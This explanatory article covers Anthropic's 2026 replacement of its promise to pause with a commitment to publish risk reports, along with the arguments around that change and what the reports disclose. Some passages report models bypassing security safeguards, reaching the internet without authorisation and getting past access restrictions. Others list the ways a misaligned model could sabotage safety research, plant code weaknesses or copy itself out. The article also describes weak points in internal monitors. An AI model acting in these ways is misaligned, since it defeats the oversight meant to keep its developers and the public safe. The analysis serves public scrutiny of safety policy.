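# Risk reports and transparency as a substitute for binding safety commitments by AI companies

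## What are risk reports and binding safety commitments?

Frontier developers are the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies explaining how a company will look for and reduce catastrophic risks in its models. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which for more than two years included a promise to stop training or releasing models if the company could not make them safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with one to publish risk reports, which are regular public documents in which the company assesses the overall risk of its models and explains why it is going ahead with them.

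The risks in question are extreme. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) gave the examples of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that could not happen without it. People might cause such a disaster by misusing a model, for instance to build a biological weapon, or a model might cause one by acting on its own in ways its designers did not intend.

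Most parts of a safety framework depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or other steps. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, described the original design as a set of "if-then" commitments, in which the company must have a particular safeguard if a model has a particular capability.

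### Who promises what, and who enforces it

Arguments about these policies often conflate two questions. The first is what the company promises, which can be to act or to disclose. A commitment to act requires the company to do something, or refrain from it, when a stated condition is met, such as pausing training when a safeguard is missing. A commitment to disclose requires it to publish information, whatever the information shows. A company that publishes its assessment of a dangerous model has kept a commitment to disclose, even if it releases the model.

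Strictly speaking, a commitment is binding only if someone other than the company can enforce it, but companies and commentators use the word more loosely. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it expected its next set of safeguards to be "difficult, binding constraints", although its policy gave no outsider the power to enforce them.

A safety commitment can require a company to act or to disclose, and either the company or the law can enforce it, which gives four combinations. Anthropic's 2023 policy was a promise to act that only the company enforced. Its risk reports rest on a promise to disclose, which again only the company enforces. Anthropic notes that California and New York now impose a legal duty to disclose, by requiring frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The clearest example of a legal duty to act is still a proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier,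 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out principles for legislation that include a government power to block risky training.

On this view, the common complaint that Anthropic abandoned a binding commitment is half right, because Anthropic did abandon a commitment to act, but that commitment was never binding in the strict sense. Anthropic itself was the enforcer both before and after the change.

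### The original promise to pause

Anthropic modeled the structure of its 2023 policy on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for handling dangerous pathogens. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter measures than the one below, and placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 measures if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication.

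Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would strengthen its security so that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Then it would have leading experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and would release it only if they failed. The policy became famous for the commitment that followed from these measures, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe.

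A fairly detailed procedure stood behind that sentence. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (a measure combining computing power and better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It would set the tests to trip early, leaving a margin of about sixfold before real danger. If a test tripped and the security measures were not ready, training would stop while staff analysed the result:

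- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one and amend the policy before resuming.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

The company also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

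The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the promise but made a pause one of the later responses. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, repeated that description. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, executives could first approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights only if those measures failed, and it would not train an equally capable model until its security was adequate. The company thought the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary".

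According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that now have such a framework.

### How firm was it?

Both early versions contained a clause that let Anthropic loosen its own rules because of someone else's actions, but the clauses differ a good deal.

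| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent, where AI would help in the defence | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
| What Anthropic might do | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Lower the safeguards it requires of itself |
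| Why that would be acceptable | The world needs an emergency response | Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small |
| What Anthropic owes in return | Consult governments and present its case publicly as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate |

The 2023 clause covers something close to wartime, while the 2024 clause covers ordinary competition if a rival is careless enough. The 2024 clause also allows reasoning about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that from other developers' models, as opposed to absolute risk, which is all the risk the model poses. In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic had refused to count rivals' language models when judging how dangerous its own were, because doing so would invite a "race to the bottom". Version 2.0 still measured a model's abilities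 against the world of 2023, so a rival's progress could not remove a threshold, but a rival's actions could now lower the safeguards that the threshold required.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also included an escape clause in the proposal for responsible scaling policies that it published in September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first version took effect. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the concept and later led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, quotes the proposal at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under METR's wording, a company that used the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities outright that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2024 footnote required a milder statement, acknowledging "the overall level of risk posed by AI systems".

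Anthropic could also amend the policy. Its board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic set up as part of its governance, but no one else had to agree. The amendments before 2026 were modest, and several relaxed a requirement as it came due. After finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published each change with its reasons, but a reader of the changelog would still have had reason to doubt that the company would pause if doing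 so seriously conflicted with its plans.

Accounts of the old promise vary. Williams and Freund conclude that the escape clause made all the commitments conditional in principle. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise them, but concedes that it was easy to read the policy as a vow to pause unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". The 2026 policy itself gives the strongest reading, describing the earlier versions as promising to keep risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 footnote. The old promise was probably a serious and detailed but revocable statement of intent, which many people took for something firmer.

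### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the language that implied a pause, and news coverage led with that change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge. Anthropic said that if one developer stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

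The rewrite split the old requirements into two columns. One lists unilateral commitments, which Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but the company declines to commit to these measures on its own. The more demanding safeguards moved into the second column, including Security Level 4, a standard from the research institute RAND that is meant to stop hostile states from stealing model weights.

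The rewrite also changed some thresholds. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to develop an affirmative case, an argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model did not meet this threshold but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing looks awkward, but it is weak evidence of motive because Karnofsky had been pressing for a rewrite since February 2025.

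Anthropic also changed its definition of catastrophe. Instead of numbers of deaths and dollars, it now refers to harms "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is a higher and vaguer threshold.

### What it kept and what it added

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers), limits on who may use a model without classifiers, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls on the model's weights. The company also kept a designated officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

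Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release of its most capable models as needed, but only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a convincing case for safety. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals were lax, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. If even one close competitor has poor safeguards, neither condition is met, which is arguably when a promise to stop would most disadvantage Anthropic.

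The main additions are commitments to disclose. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Developers already published system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for a single model at its release. A risk report covers all of Anthropic's public models together, as well as some models in internal deployment, meaning that the company uses them itself, often before or without releasing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August bases its assessment of models that might act against their developers' intentions on eight numbered claims, so that readers can identify which one they dispute.

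Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report if the company judges the risk from the whole industry's models to be high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to that risk to justify going ahead. Anthropic must also obtain an external review if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version is significantly redacted. An independent organisation then reads a nearly complete version and publishes its own assessment.

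The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic says that these are not hard commitments and that it will grade its own progress in public. One goal was to build an in-house method that could find ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

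Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. In the first, version 3.1, Anthropic responded to readers who had found parts of the text unclear, and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy does not require it. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current text, on a page where it calls the policy "voluntary". Except in the two situations that depend on competitors, the policy sets no condition that Anthropic must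 meet before ending such a pause.

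## Why would an AI company replace a promise to stop with a promise to report?

Anthropic's main public explanation for the 2026 rewrite was competition, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives other reasons too. He argues that a company that pauses alone helps its less careful rivals, that some of the safeguards in the old policy were unachievable, and that the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. He adds that the evidence of danger is usually too unclear to justify stopping, and that staff do more work towards hard goals than towards impossible ones.

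In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky bases the case for the change on the policy's three original aims: to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about how dangerous the models are. A voluntary pause was never a core aim. He also wants as much risk reduction as possible per unit of "business pain". He thinks a rule that burdens the business but adds little safety wastes the time of the people who care most about safety, tempts everyone else to satisfy only its wording, and provokes a backlash. Readers who think AI companies should stop regardless of the harm to their business will disagree with him here.

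### Pausing alone

Suppose Anthropic stops training while it improves its security. Its rivals keep training, and after some months one of them has the strongest model. Customers, researchers and money move to that company, while Anthropic loses influence with governments and no longer has one of the most advanced models to study. Karnofsky denies that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from holding back together but each has a reason to defect. He thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

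*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model in which companies compete for a commercial prize that depends on when they arrive, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. Each company ignores part of the danger it creates for the others, so it has a reason to go too fast. The paper also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits in September 2026. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each company still chooses how much effort to put into research.

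*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can each race, slow down or stop at any time. In one strategy it describes, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety work or its rival catches up. This lets the leader stop alone for a while without falling behind, so Karnofsky's argument is weakest for a company with a long lead.

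Anthropic itself concedes in version 3.0 of the policy that the situation it fears, in which careful companies stop and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen", although it thinks the situation likely enough to prepare for. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic's strategy of pulling other companies towards better practices still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) notes this admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Anthropic can improve the industry from second place, then losing first place harms safety less than the argument against pausing assumes.

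Two leading companies have since slowed down anyway. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. Anthropic's November pause also delays the main training run of its next model until at least January. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. These delays are only a mild test of Karnofsky's claim, because he feared a pause that might last for years. It is also too early to tell whether either company has fallen behind its competitors.

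Karnofsky also predicted in February that a lone pause would fail as a warning, making Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and helping its rivals recruit and raise money. The politics have changed a lot since then. Amodei called for slower development in September, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Karnofsky allowed that a lone pause might become a good idea if conditions changed. He also pointed out that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, which is roughly what Amodei did.

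Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, but they think it obliges Anthropic to do more than rewrite its commitments. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign hard for regulation, and in early 2026 they thought it was doing less than its own argument required. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly address their criticism.

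### Safeguards out of reach

The old policy left its higher safety levels largely undefined, but people at Anthropic generally took them to require security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years they would build models that needed such security. Karnofsky saw no way to have it ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff who tried to prepare could either pursue projects that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

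Anthropic's evidence does not fully support its conclusion. The company quotes RAND's statement that Security Level 5, a standard for resisting the world's most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic also gave up its commitment to the less demanding Level 4, and the quotation does not show that Level 4 is impossible.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agrees that the goal was unrealistic and blames Anthropic for setting it. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he repeatedly told the company's employees that they could not achieve this kind of security, and was told he lacked the expertise to judge. He thinks the promise did harm in the meantime, because people who wanted the United States to build powerful AI before China trusted Anthropic's commitment and made plans that assumed it could keep its models from Chinese spies. Outsiders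 can't check his account of private conversations. Still, if the safeguards were as far out of reach as Karnofsky says, the company should have been much more careful about promising them.

### A rule that punishes bad news

Anthropic's policy would have required a pause or slowdown if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky thinks this would have badly damaged the company and done the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove its cause.

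Pressure of this kind matters most when the evidence leaves a lot of room for judgement, as it does here. Anthropic gives the example of biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

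Karnofsky expects the industry to spend a long time in what he calls a grey zone, where a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. The original policy assumed that a company would cross a recognisable line and could then use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. A company that stops in the grey zone has no such evidence, and he fears that people would accuse it of raising a false alarm.

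In a comment on Karnofsky's post, aysja objected to both arguments. Aysja argued that if Anthropic feels pressure to misrepresent its risks, people should doubt its ability to govern itself, and that dropping the consequences will not end the conflict between the company's success and safety. Aysja also argued that if nobody can measure the danger, no company can know that it is acting safely, which is an odd reason to abandon red lines. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance anyone feels to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

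This reply does not refute the point about red lines. A policy still has to settle who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, so doubt counted in favour of caution under the old policy. The new policy lets a company that is in doubt about the more advanced dangers go ahead as long as it explains its decision.

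### The price of honesty, with numbers

An example with invented numbers shows what Karnofsky's argument gets right and what it leaves out. Suppose releasing a model on time is worth $100 million to a company. The model has crossed a threshold, but the evidence is unclear enough that the company could write a slanted report denying it.

- If the threshold forces a pause and the safeguards aren't ready, an honest company has to release late, which is worth only $40 million.
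- If the threshold forces only disclosure, an honest company can release on time but loses $10 million to bad publicity.
- A shaded report avoids both losses. There is a 20% chance that someone exposes it, which would cost the company $150 million, so the expected cost is $30 million.
- The company could instead build the safeguards in advance for $25 million. An honest report then costs it nothing more under either rule.

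| What the company does | Expected gain if crossing forces a pause | Expected gain if crossing forces only disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the safeguards and reports honestly | $75 million | $75 million |
| Skips the safeguards and reports honestly | $40 million | $90 million |
| Skips the safeguards and shades the report | $70 million | $70 million |

In the first case, the company can't build the safeguards in time, which rules out the top row. It then gains $30 million by slanting its report under the pause rule, but $20 million by being honest under the disclosure rule. Karnofsky is right that removing the penalty makes the company more honest.

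The new policy looks worse if the company can build the safeguards. Under the pause rule, the company's best choice is to build them, and it then has nothing to hide. Under the disclosure rule, it does better to skip them and admit it, so the public gets an honest report about a less safe model. With these numbers, the company would build any safeguard costing less than $30 million to avoid a pause, but only those costing less than $10 million to avoid bad publicity.

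The $30 million limit comes from the expected cost of getting caught. If honesty costs more than that, through a pause or public anger, a company without safeguards will prefer to shade its report. If outside reviewers with good access raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 50%, shading would be worth only $25 million. The company would then report honestly even if it had to pause, and it would pay up to $60 million for safeguards to avoid pausing. The pressure Karnofsky describes is therefore an argument for better outside checking at least as much as for dropping the pause. These figures illustrate the incentives and are not predictions about Anthropic, because real companies also have motives besides money, and employees who might leak the truth or refuse to shade a report.

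### Goals that people can reach

Karnofsky doubts that the threat of a pause drove the safety work at Anthropic. He gives more credit to everyone in the company knowing that its leaders had publicly declared a goal. His main example is the effort to stop people from tricking models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block such requests largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Busy people with other priorities cooperated because the goal was official and was difficult but possible.

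When the company turned to the next safety level, this urgency disappeared. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he is trying to beat his own record than the world record. For the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, he and his colleagues asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was feasible. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep staff working towards the goals.

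The classifiers date from when the policy still threatened a pause, so their success can't show that public goals work as well without that threat. Habryka also doubted in the comments that the classifiers would much delay a determined attacker. A researcher who had tested them replied that his team had found a way past the biological filters in about 40 hours of work and reported it, after which the hole was patched.

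Mowshowitz agrees that public goals help, but he expects them to be weak when a company would rather not meet them. He also worries that Anthropic will invest too little in precautions if it never has to stop. Chris Painter of METR, whom he quotes, liked the emphasis on published roadmaps and risk reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Karnofsky himself calls it an open question whether the roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

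### Why promise something that will hurt to keep?

Karnofsky asks people to judge the rewrite on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening old promises. Economists have known for decades that this can be a poor way to judge a promise, because much of a promise's value comes before anyone has to keep it.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* realising in graduate school that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat. This could be disastrous if the enemy attacks, but an enemy that sees the burning bridges may decide not to. One commenter on Karnofsky's post made a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence. Retaliation does no good once the missiles have landed, but the expectation of it may stop anyone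 from launching them.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used related reasoning to show that a government that picks the best policy at every moment can end up with worse results than one that follows a fixed rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* illustrates this with a river that seldom floods. A government announces that it will not bail out flood victims, but once a flood has destroyed homes, helping the victims is desirable, so it pays. People learn to expect this and have less reason to avoid building near the river. The problem doesn't require greed or bad faith. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it was that the problem arises even when everyone in the society has the same tastes.

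An AI company can face the same problem. When a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, managers will have sensible reasons for going ahead, including the ones Karnofsky gives. Staff will work hard to finish the safeguards on time if they believe the company will otherwise stop, but they have less reason to if they expect managers to go ahead anyway.

Schelling's theory only partly supports the old promise. An army that burns the bridges behind it threatens its enemy, but a company that promises to pause gives its rival a chance to get ahead, so the promise won't deter a rival that wants to win. It could still influence the company's own staff, and perhaps governments. To work as Schelling describes, the promise would also have to be hard to withdraw, but Anthropic's board could amend the policy whenever it chose.

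A company also has to get a fixed rule right before committing to it. Karnofsky says he has a private document on when it would be wise for one company to pause alone, but has very little confidence that anyone could state the conditions precisely enough to commit to them in advance. That worry is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, but it applies less to smaller promises. Williams and Freund suggest, for instance, that Anthropic could have guaranteed minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability.

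### The people who believed the promise

No outside body enforced the old policy, so the main penalty for breaking it was people's anger. Mowshowitz says this anger was "exactly the enforcement mechanism" and objects that Karnofsky treats it as one more reason to avoid firm commitments.

Several people say they or others relied on the promise. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. When a critic complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger now says he was explaining what the policy's conditions were, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them.

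Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that Anthropic used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputes parts of this in an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz, but agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment. He adds that early statements by the company and its staff, including his own, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it. Much of the evidence is private recollection, but Thomas's admission makes the complaint hard to dismiss.

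Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to drop it, but he also thinks people should hold promise-breakers to account. Both want Anthropic to stop using the word "committed" for things it only intends to do. Mowshowitz has committed to saying publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and loses something important by doing so. The current delay, which Nolan puts at six weeks or more, probably doesn't qualify yet.

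### What else could Anthropic have done?

Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, but then it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency, which they think is the best option. Their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied it, mainly because of the risk reports and the roadmap.

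They still think dropping the promise to stop is a serious loss. Pausing is costly, so it is a believable signal that a company thinks the danger is real, and this might push governments to act. They don't think governments would react the same way to a risk report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable but defends releasing the model. The loss bothers them less than it bothers others because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

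Anthropic could also have kept the old promise and published the new policy as its plan for when it invoked its escape clause. This would have kept some pressure on the company for longer. Karnofsky concedes that it would not obviously have been wrong, but he objects that staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow, and that a last-minute retreat would have taught other companies to scrap their promises as soon as they became inconvenient. Mowshowitz, despite his criticism, also prefers an early admission to a later breach.

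Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy only the weakening, and will cut back their own promises without publishing more. Most of those companies had promised little to begin with, and Anthropic's promise, despite its exceptions, was one of the firmest in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies on whether they had a clear policy of halting development until their controls were good enough. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50%, although xAI said only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down. The other eight scored 25% or less.

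Karnofsky hopes that rivals will copy the risk reports too. He admits that nothing in the policy's text forces a company to make them good, and he is counting on outsiders to compare different companies' reports and put pressure on companies whose reports fall short.

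## What is a risk report supposed to disclose?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has about five pages on what a risk report must contain, who approves it and what the company may leave out. Anthropic has published two of these reports, in February and August 2026. The August report is 186 pages long and is the only one Anthropic has written under the current rules, so it is the best guide to how those rules work in practice.

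Besides the test results and safeguards found in a system card, Anthropic must explain how a catastrophe could happen and how much danger remains with the safeguards in place. It also promises to look hard for evidence that its models are dangerous and to share what it finds.

### Which models, and how often

Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic has to include every model that was publicly available on that date, but an internal model only if the company has decided that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. For internal models, only two kinds of risk count: a model acting against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting, and the automation of research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies. An internal model that was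 dangerous only because it knew more about pathogens would not, although Anthropic warns elsewhere in the same policy that malicious employees could misuse internal tools that have fewer restrictions than its public products.

The August report has a coverage date of 15 July and came out on 14 August, so Anthropic used the full 30 days. Mowshowitz reviews it section by section in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report covers two unreleased models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5, then the strongest model Anthropic offered outside the company. Model 2 is somewhat stronger, but how much depends on the measure. On Anthropic's capability index it gains only about 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to a month of progress. On CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the cause of problems Anthropic's staff have already solved, it scores 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos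 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company does not plan to release Model 2, so no system card for a public launch would have described it.

The August report came about six months after the first, close to the longest gap the policy allows, and the third is due by mid-February 2027. The policy also calls for an analysis between reports when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It calls for one, too, when an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must publish that analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model is riskier, though staff may have been using the model for some time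 before that decision.

In an assessment of one model, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It has also begun to publish incident reports that the policy does not require. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

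### Threats and evidence

In its risk reports, Anthropic must explain how it chose the threats it assesses, describe each one, and give the evidence about what every covered model can do and how it behaves. It must cover at least the four threats in its policy: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and new types of these weapons.

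The August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic damage. For example, it might deliberately do poor safety research, plant weaknesses in code for a later model to use, corrupt the training data of its successors, or copy itself out of the company's computers. Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that current models are bad at doing such things secretly. In tests, they struggled to disguise their actions and to reason without writing their reasoning down. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts the evidence, because a model that could act secretly might also recognise a test and hide that ability. Anthropic concedes that the models may be better at acting secretly than it believes, and that many of its other claims would then fail too.

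The biological section gives numerical estimates. For a new type of weapon to cause a disaster much worse than Covid-19, someone has to try to make it, succeed, and then release it on purpose or by accident. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic estimates that each group with the means has a 1% to 10% chance of trying, that an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and that a finished weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of getting out. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Ten such groups would give Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

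Mowshowitz finds the estimates too low, especially for attempts by large states and for accidental release. Because Anthropic published the steps, he can say which ones he disputes, and anyone can calculate how changing them would affect the result. For example, if half of the ten groups made an attempt, the top of the range would rise from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10.

The evidence on other questions is weaker. Anthropic also asked whether AI is speeding up other technologies that could upset the balance of power, and it estimated an acceleration of about 10% for robotics based on one interview. On AI research itself, it reports that its models write a large majority of its production code, and that its clearest tests no longer measure improvements because the models score too well.

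### Safeguards and how well they work

For each covered model, Anthropic must describe its security, its protections against misuse and its work on alignment, and discuss how effective they are. It also commits to following the practices it describes or reporting noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. The company can therefore weaken a safeguard it has described, but it must disclose the change within months. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

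The August report is unusually frank about how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its own models. AI monitors read records of what the models did and flag suspicious behaviour. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then read roughly 50 of the remaining cases a week. Anthropic discloses that the system misses some employees' use and that there are simple ways to switch it off. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they did not name these.

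Mowshowitz objects that the monitors skip steps in which a model uses no outside tools, so it can predict when it could plan or try to persuade a user unmonitored. He also objects that protection against theft of the models, including Model 2, is still at ASL-3, which is not meant to stop hostile states. Readers are more likely to see why this matters when it appears next to an account of what Model 2 can do, though a system card might have mentioned it too.

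### The ratings

After describing the evidence and safeguards, Anthropic has to judge how much absolute risk remains from each threat and overall. The August ratings were all "low", but two had been "very low" in February.

| Threat | August rating | Change since February | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Low | Up from "very low" | Incidents during cybersecurity tests |
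| Automated research | Low | Same rating, less confidence | The clearest tests no longer register progress |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Low | Up from "very low" | A long gap in the filters |
| New types of chemical and biological weapon | Low | No rise | Models fall short of a rewritten threshold |

The information about which ratings changed comes from a blogger's reading of the August report, titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The February baseline for automated research is less certain, because METR (2026) reviewed that part of the first report in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

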